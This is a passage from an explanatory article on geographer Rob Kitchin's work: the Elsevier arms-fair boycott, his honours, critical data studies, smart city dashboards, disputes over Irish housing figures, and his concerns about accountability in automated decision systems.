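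Kitchin replied in the same journal with *Elsevier, the arms trade, and forms of protest* (2007). He said he was no apologist for the company and had pressed its senior managers to change. But he thought it unfair to single out one publisher when universities also took military contracts and invested in arms firms. He argued that a boycott would hurt academics, who needed publications to get jobs and promotion, and waste the work of hundreds of people who had already written entries. He wanted campaigners to start with the arms industry, the government and the media, then approach Reed Exhibitions, and only later put pressure on Elsevier, with a boycott as the last resort. Meanwhile, authors could write about the arms trade in their entries, as some had done.

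As an editor, he had an obvious interest in keeping his authors, but his point about who a boycott would hurt was fair. He was not quite right that campaigners had gone straight to a boycott. The psychologist Tom Stafford recalls in *Lessons from the Campaign against Elsevier* (2009) that they had been writing to the company since 2005, and that in July of that year it told him it did not intend to change its policy.

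Reed Elsevier announced on 1 June 2007 that it would leave the arms fair business. By late April only 16 people had officially boycotted the encyclopedia, so the geographers' boycott alone can't explain the decision. Chatterton and Maxey, in *Whatever Happened to Ethics and Responsibility in Geography?*, gave most of the credit to doctors and lawyers. Editors at *The Lancet*, an Elsevier journal, had publicly criticised the company, the rival *British Medical Journal* had called for a boycott, and a charitable trust had sold £2m of shares. Stafford did not boycott Elsevier, and like Kitchin he preferred persuasion. But the campaign succeeded by embarrassing the publisher, which Kitchin had wanted to leave until later. Defence shows also made up only 0.5 per cent of the group's revenue, which helped the campaign.

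### Honours

Besides the Meridian award for *Code/Space*, Academia Europaea lists these major honours:

- 2012: the Cantemir Prize, from the Berendel Foundation, for *The Map Reader*, a collection on the theory of maps that he edited with Dodge and Chris Perkins
- 2013: the Royal Irish Academy's Gold Medal for the Social Sciences, for outstanding contributions to those subjects
- 2015: election to the Royal Irish Academy, Ireland's national academy
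- 2015: the Association of American Geographers' Media Achievement Award
- 2018: Maynooth's first university-wide Research Achievement Award
- 2019: election to Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars

The housing crash had made him a regular voice in the Irish news for several years before he won the media award. By 2019 he had given 103 radio interviews and appeared on television 21 times. The Digital Repository of Ireland won three national e-government awards in 2015 and AIRO won a digital geography prize in 2014, but the credit for those belongs to their teams as much as to him.

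Academia Europaea last updated its list in 2021. The Royal Geographical Society's more recent biography, *Professor Rob Kitchin*, mentions his second ERC grant but no later prize. It also omits most of the honours above, so he may have won others since 2021.

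## What does he argue about data, algorithms and smart cities?

In 2010 Kitchin argued in public over how many Irish homes were empty. In *The Data Revolution* (2014) he made the more general argument that people make data rather than find them. The Latin word *data* means "things given", but Kitchin thinks "things taken" would be more accurate, because somebody always chooses what to record.

In *Towards critical data studies*, Kitchin and his NIRSA colleague Tracey Lauriault (2014) argued that politics enters data before anyone uses them. People have to agree on categories, units and procedures before they can count anything, and they often argue over them. Borrowing a phrase from earlier scholars, Kitchin and Lauriault described data as always already "cooked". Scientists and officials have usually treated data as raw material, so that a census table, for example, is neutral and politics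 comes in only when people use it.

Kitchin argues that nobody can judge a figure without knowing who produced it, how, and what for. When he describes data as "cooked", he does not mean that they are invented. He thinks some figures are much better than others, and he has spent years trying to improve them.

### What makes big data big?

Kitchin had also listed seven traits that writers commonly gave to big data:

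- volume: there is a lot of it
- velocity: it arrives in or near real time
- variety: it mixes tables, text, images and so on
- exhaustivity: it covers a whole population or system, not a sample
- resolution: it is detailed, with a unique label for each person or thing
- relationality: it shares fields with other data, so people can join them up
- flexibility: people can add new fields, and the dataset can grow quickly

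In 2016 he and Gavin McArdle, a computer scientist on his team, checked 26 datasets against this list of seven traits. Only a handful had all seven, and some were not large. A sensor network, for example, constantly produces records, but each may contain only a few numbers.

Velocity and exhaustivity proved to be the traits that distinguish big data from other data. A census covers everybody but is taken only every few years, while an opinion poll can be quick but covers only a sample. A record of every payment on a city's buses, updated as passengers board, has both traits, so it counts as big data even if it fits on a laptop.

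McArdle and Kitchin chose datasets that others already called big, so their study is better evidence of what big datasets have in common than of what small ones lack. In *Critical Data Studies*, a guide to the field's vocabulary, Kitchin (2025) adds that some researchers prefer to define big data by how people process it. The study's result is still useful for thinking about privacy, because a small dataset that continuously covers everyone can be more intrusive than an enormous archive.

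### A register with houses missing

The name "critical data studies" came from the geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher, who called for such a field in May 2014. They set it seven tasks, including showing whose interests data serve and finding socially progressive uses for data. Two months later, Kitchin and Lauriault proposed a way to do this work.

They suggested studying the data assemblage, which is a data system together with the ideas, money, laws, people, practices and places that shape it. A census assemblage, for instance, includes the law that requires people to fill in the form, the officials who negotiate the questions and the businesses that use the results.

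They added the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of a looping effect, in which classifying people can change them. Once doctors have a name for a condition, some people begin to describe themselves by it. Governments build clinics and train specialists to treat it, and the specialists then produce more data in the same categories.

Ireland's Building Control Management System (BCMS), a national register of construction work, is an example of an assemblage. Kitchin, Davret and colleagues traced its history in *Assemblage theory, data systems and data ecosystems* (2024), which became a journal article in 2025. Before 2014, 34 local authorities monitored construction separately, some of them on paper, and unqualified staff could certify that a building met the rules. The property boom had left thousands of buildings with poor workmanship, inadequate fire protection or pyrite, a mineral that can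 swell and crack a house. New regulations therefore required completion certificates, and public bodies created BCMS to hold them.

Then the minister responsible, Alan Kelly, decided that the certificates would cost too much for people building a single house or an extension, and let them opt out. The project team added an opt-out to the software, so the register no longer recorded every completed house. Someone who studied only the database could see that houses were missing but not why.

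BCMS is also only one of many planning systems, and nobody is in charge of them all. When Kitchin and colleagues interviewed 29 officials in the summer of 2023, they found that each development got a new reference number at every stage from planning to construction, which made developments hard to track. They also found that the planning appeals board was still printing its emails for the paper file.

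The case gives good reason to look beyond the database, but it gives less support to the theory. Like the framework for software that Kitchin proposed in 2016, the theory lists factors that might matter but doesn't indicate which ones will. A minister's decision mattered a great deal in this case, but the researchers had to learn that from the project's history.

### How to study an algorithm

An algorithm is a set of steps for turning instructions and data into a result. Kitchin's 2017 article "Thinking critically about and researching algorithms" sets out the difficulties of studying them. Companies keep the valuable ones secret, as Google does with its search ranking algorithm. An algorithm may also work alongside hundreds of others, so it is hard to tell which one produced an outcome. Its behaviour depends on the circumstances, and changes as programmers patch it or as it learns from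 new data.

He compared six methods, each of which leaves something out:

| Method | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | The actual rules, and how they changed | Owners seldom release it, and it can be very tangled |
| Write a similar algorithm oneself | The choices a programmer has to make | The researcher isn't under the same pressures |
| Feed in test data and compare the results | How inputs affect outputs | The rules remain a guess |
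| Interview or observe programmers | Why they made their choices | They may not know the effects |
| Study the whole assemblage | The laws, money and institutions involved | It takes a long time |
| Watch the algorithm in use | What it does to people | Other causes are hard to rule out |

Kitchin recommended combining the methods, which is sensible because they have different weaknesses. The second method also partly addresses Wilson's complaint that *Code/Space* never suggested critics should write software.

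### The smart city and its dashboard

Kitchin led The Programmable City from 2013 to 2018. His team interviewed officials and companies and observed projects, mainly in Dublin, with Boston as the comparison.

Kitchin argued in a 2016 article on the ethics of smart cities that asking for consent, the usual privacy safeguard, hardly works in the street, because nobody can read a privacy notice for every camera and sensor on the way to work. Removing names isn't enough either. If a system replaces each person's name with a code that stays the same, it still builds up a record of that person's movements, and somebody may work out who they are.

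He also worried about social sorting, in which organisations use data to put people into groups and treat the groups differently. His example in the 2025 guide is predictive policing software, which can learn from racially biased records and send officers back to the same black neighbourhoods. A related danger is "control creep", when data gathered for one purpose are used for another. Most of this argument concerns what such systems make possible, and it relies on cases from many places. It is weaker evidence of how much harm they had done in Dublin.

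In 2017 Kitchin and four colleagues described a network of "urban technocrats" running smart cities, including chief technology officers, consultants and engineers, who believed that technology could solve urban problems. But many urban problems are disagreements. Even if software shortens the average car journey, people still have to decide how much of the road cars should have. Two years later Paolo Cardullo and Kitchin examined self-described "citizen-centric" projects in Dublin. In most of them, citizens could use a service or give feedback, but companies and officials had already decided what the project was for.

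Kitchin was by then building smart city tools himself. In 2014 his team and Dublin City Council launched the Dublin Dashboard, a website of charts and maps about the city, some with live data. In 2016 the team began the Building City Dashboards project, which extended the work to Cork and brought in the national statistics and mapping agencies.

Kitchin knew the objections to dashboards. A city that ranks itself against others may be comparing places with different resources and aims, and managers may neglect anything the dashboard leaves out. For a 2016 article, "The praxis and politics of building urban dashboards", he, McArdle and Sophia Maalsen used the project's correspondence and their own observations to study how the dashboard came about. They concluded that it gave a particular picture of Dublin, which depended on the data and technology available to them and on their relations with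 the council, but that building it had also changed how the institutions involved handled data. Two of the three authors had built the website, so they knew the process well and had an interest in thinking it worthwhile.

### Counting homes again

Kitchin returned to housing with Data Stories, a project that runs from 2022 to 2027. Wray (2022), in *‘Data stories’ could help address Dublin’s housing crisis*, reported a European grant of €2.4m to map Dublin's property and planning data and present them creatively. Kitchin, in *All posts by Rob Kitchin*, advertised one-year posts for artists and writers, at €32,000 each, to work alongside the researchers.

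For Kitchin (2025), in *Data debates in urban development*, the subject was the arguments people have about housing figures. The team interviewed 135 people in 78 organisations, and he collected 138 newspaper stories. He found 16 disputes and examined two of them. One was over empty homes:

| Source | Test for vacancy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census, April 2016 | Habitable, with nobody there on repeated visits | 183,312 in Ireland |
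| GeoDirectory, June 2017 | Postal workers' observations | 96,000 in Ireland |
| Dublin councils, by January 2018 | Desk research and visits to a sample of homes | 900–1,000 in Dublin, where the census had 31,459 |
| Tax authority, 2023 | Electricity use | 25,000 in Ireland that might owe a vacancy tax |

After exemptions, fewer than 3,000 homes owed the tax.

Kitchin concludes that people agree only that nobody knows the true vacancy rate. But there may be no single true rate. A flat between tenants counts as vacant on census night but occupied over the year, so census and electricity meter data can both be accurate. This difference in timing can't explain the whole discrepancy, since one Dublin council thought only 77 of the 4,596 homes the census listed as vacant were really empty.

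He had been a party to this dispute. In 2010 people rang the NIRSA researchers to shout abuse about their estimates. He now writes that the 2011 census "largely confirmed" the various models. This overstates the accuracy of NIRSA's first figure, which was too high.

The second dispute was about how many homes builders were finishing. Since the 1970s the housing department had counted new connections to the electricity network. In February 2017 the architect Mel Reynolds argued that builders had completed about 8,000 homes in 2016, not the official 15,000. Other critics agreed, using energy certificates and tax records. The minister, Simon Coveney, defended the method, but his successor had it reviewed. In June 2018 the Central Statistics Office reported 53,578 new homes between 2011 and 2017, where the department had counted 85,500. Thousands of the extra connections were reconnections, older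 houses on unfinished estates, or buildings that were not homes at all. (Kitchin gives the overcount as 30,922, but his totals differ by 31,922, so there is a slip somewhere.)

In 2023 a data company used BCMS to challenge the new figures as well. It found 23,751 completions in 2022, compared with the official figure of 29,851. The statistics office replied that BCMS left out more than 5,500 one-off houses, the kind whose builders Kelly had allowed to opt out. Those houses would explain nearly all of the difference, but one of Kitchin's interviewees said the company had already accounted for them.

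Kitchin argues that better methods alone seldom end such disputes. The parties also need to agree on what they are measuring, and someone independent should produce the figures. The dispute over vacancy supports his argument, but the one over completions supports it only partly. Statisticians found the mistake in the completions figures by comparing the connections with other records, and this quietened the dispute for almost five years.

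He has also turned the research into fiction. *Fictions, Frictions & Evictions* (Kitchin, 2026) collects 208 stories of exactly 100 words each about the politics of housing data. According to Data Stories' *Young Visiting Scholar Grant in Bordeaux*, he wrote one a week for four years, and the book accompanied an exhibition in Dublin in October 2026. Fiction may get people who would never read an article about a planning database to care about one, but the stories need support from the interviews behind them because fiction can't show how common a problem is.

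### Can a critic also build?

Kitchin concedes in the guide that critical data studies mostly uses qualitative methods, such as interviews, which leaves the field open to the objection that its scholars rarely analyse data themselves. He has worked with data himself, having estimated the number of vacant homes in every county, helped to match data across the Irish border and built dashboards. In 2021 he and a colleague also examined whether smart city data could be used to produce new official statistics. The objection partly applies to his 2025 article, though. It explains very well why people distrust the completions figures, but it doesn't establish who was right, because Kitchin did not match the records for 2022 himself.

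One worry is that a critic who builds things for the government will go easy on it. The housing scholar Chris Allen argued in 2011 that being critical means taking sides, not learning to play the "policy research" game. Kitchin (2024) disagrees in *Performing Critical Data Studies from the Inside*, arguing that academics who want a better policy should help write it, because reports alone seldom change much. He joined the steering committee of Dublin's open data site in 2013, and his team ran workshops for the city's smart city programme. Neither side paid the other, but the researchers got access to officials for interviews.

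Kitchin says he accepts decisions he considers "suboptimal or regressive" so that he can stay involved, but he puts his objections on record and would leave if something became intolerable. He found officials more willing to hear criticism than he had expected, if it came with evidence and helped them make progress. Criticism that a project should not exist may not meet that second condition.

His record suggests that he kept a good deal of independence. He and Cardullo criticised Dublin's smart city projects in print after he had spent years working with the people who ran them. It is less clear whether insiders achieve more than outsiders. He admits that much of what the All-Island Research Observatory called for has not happened. In the completions dispute, an architect, an economist, a housing academic and several journalists challenged the figures from outside, and the state's own statisticians,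 who had access to the records, then corrected them. Both groups seem to have been necessary.

### The guide, and artificial intelligence

The 2025 guide has 413 entries, from "abduction" to "zombie data", which can mean a false figure that people keep quoting. Furman (2026), in *Rob Kitchin, Critical Data Studies*, praised its clarity and its attention to politics, but thought the short entries compressed difficult debates and gave too few citations to trace where ideas came from. That seems fair, though a glossary has to compress to some extent. At least one entry, "volume", contains a slip. Kitchin says the storage a dataset needs is the number of records plus the size of each, but the two should be multiplied.

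The guide is also the best source for his views on artificial intelligence (AI). He considers the word "intelligence" mainly an analogy, applied to systems that learn to some degree and make decisions on their own. How well they do this depends heavily on their training data, which can introduce serious bias and error. He thinks most writing about automation pays too much attention to algorithms and too little to data, a view in keeping with his book *The Data Revolution*.

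He accepts that AI can replace some professional work, including in law, medicine and finance. His main concern is accountability. He distinguishes systems in which people make the key decisions, systems that people supervise, and systems that act without them. If a welfare system wrongly cuts off someone's payments and nobody can explain why, that person has no good way to appeal. Kitchin and Dodge raised much the same problem in *Code/Space*, before the current wave of AI.

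In 2025 he and three colleagues applied this caution to planning. They argued that Ireland's patchwork of planning systems was "good enough", because planners can't stop work while somebody designs a perfect replacement, and that claims that AI tools would fix it needed careful assessment. Their argument is persuasive about the obstacles, since a better model won't by itself give a building a single reference number or add the houses missing from a register. But AI might be good at matching messy records from different systems, which makes the argument less persuasive as a forecast. No public statement by Kitchin on catastrophic risk from AI is known.
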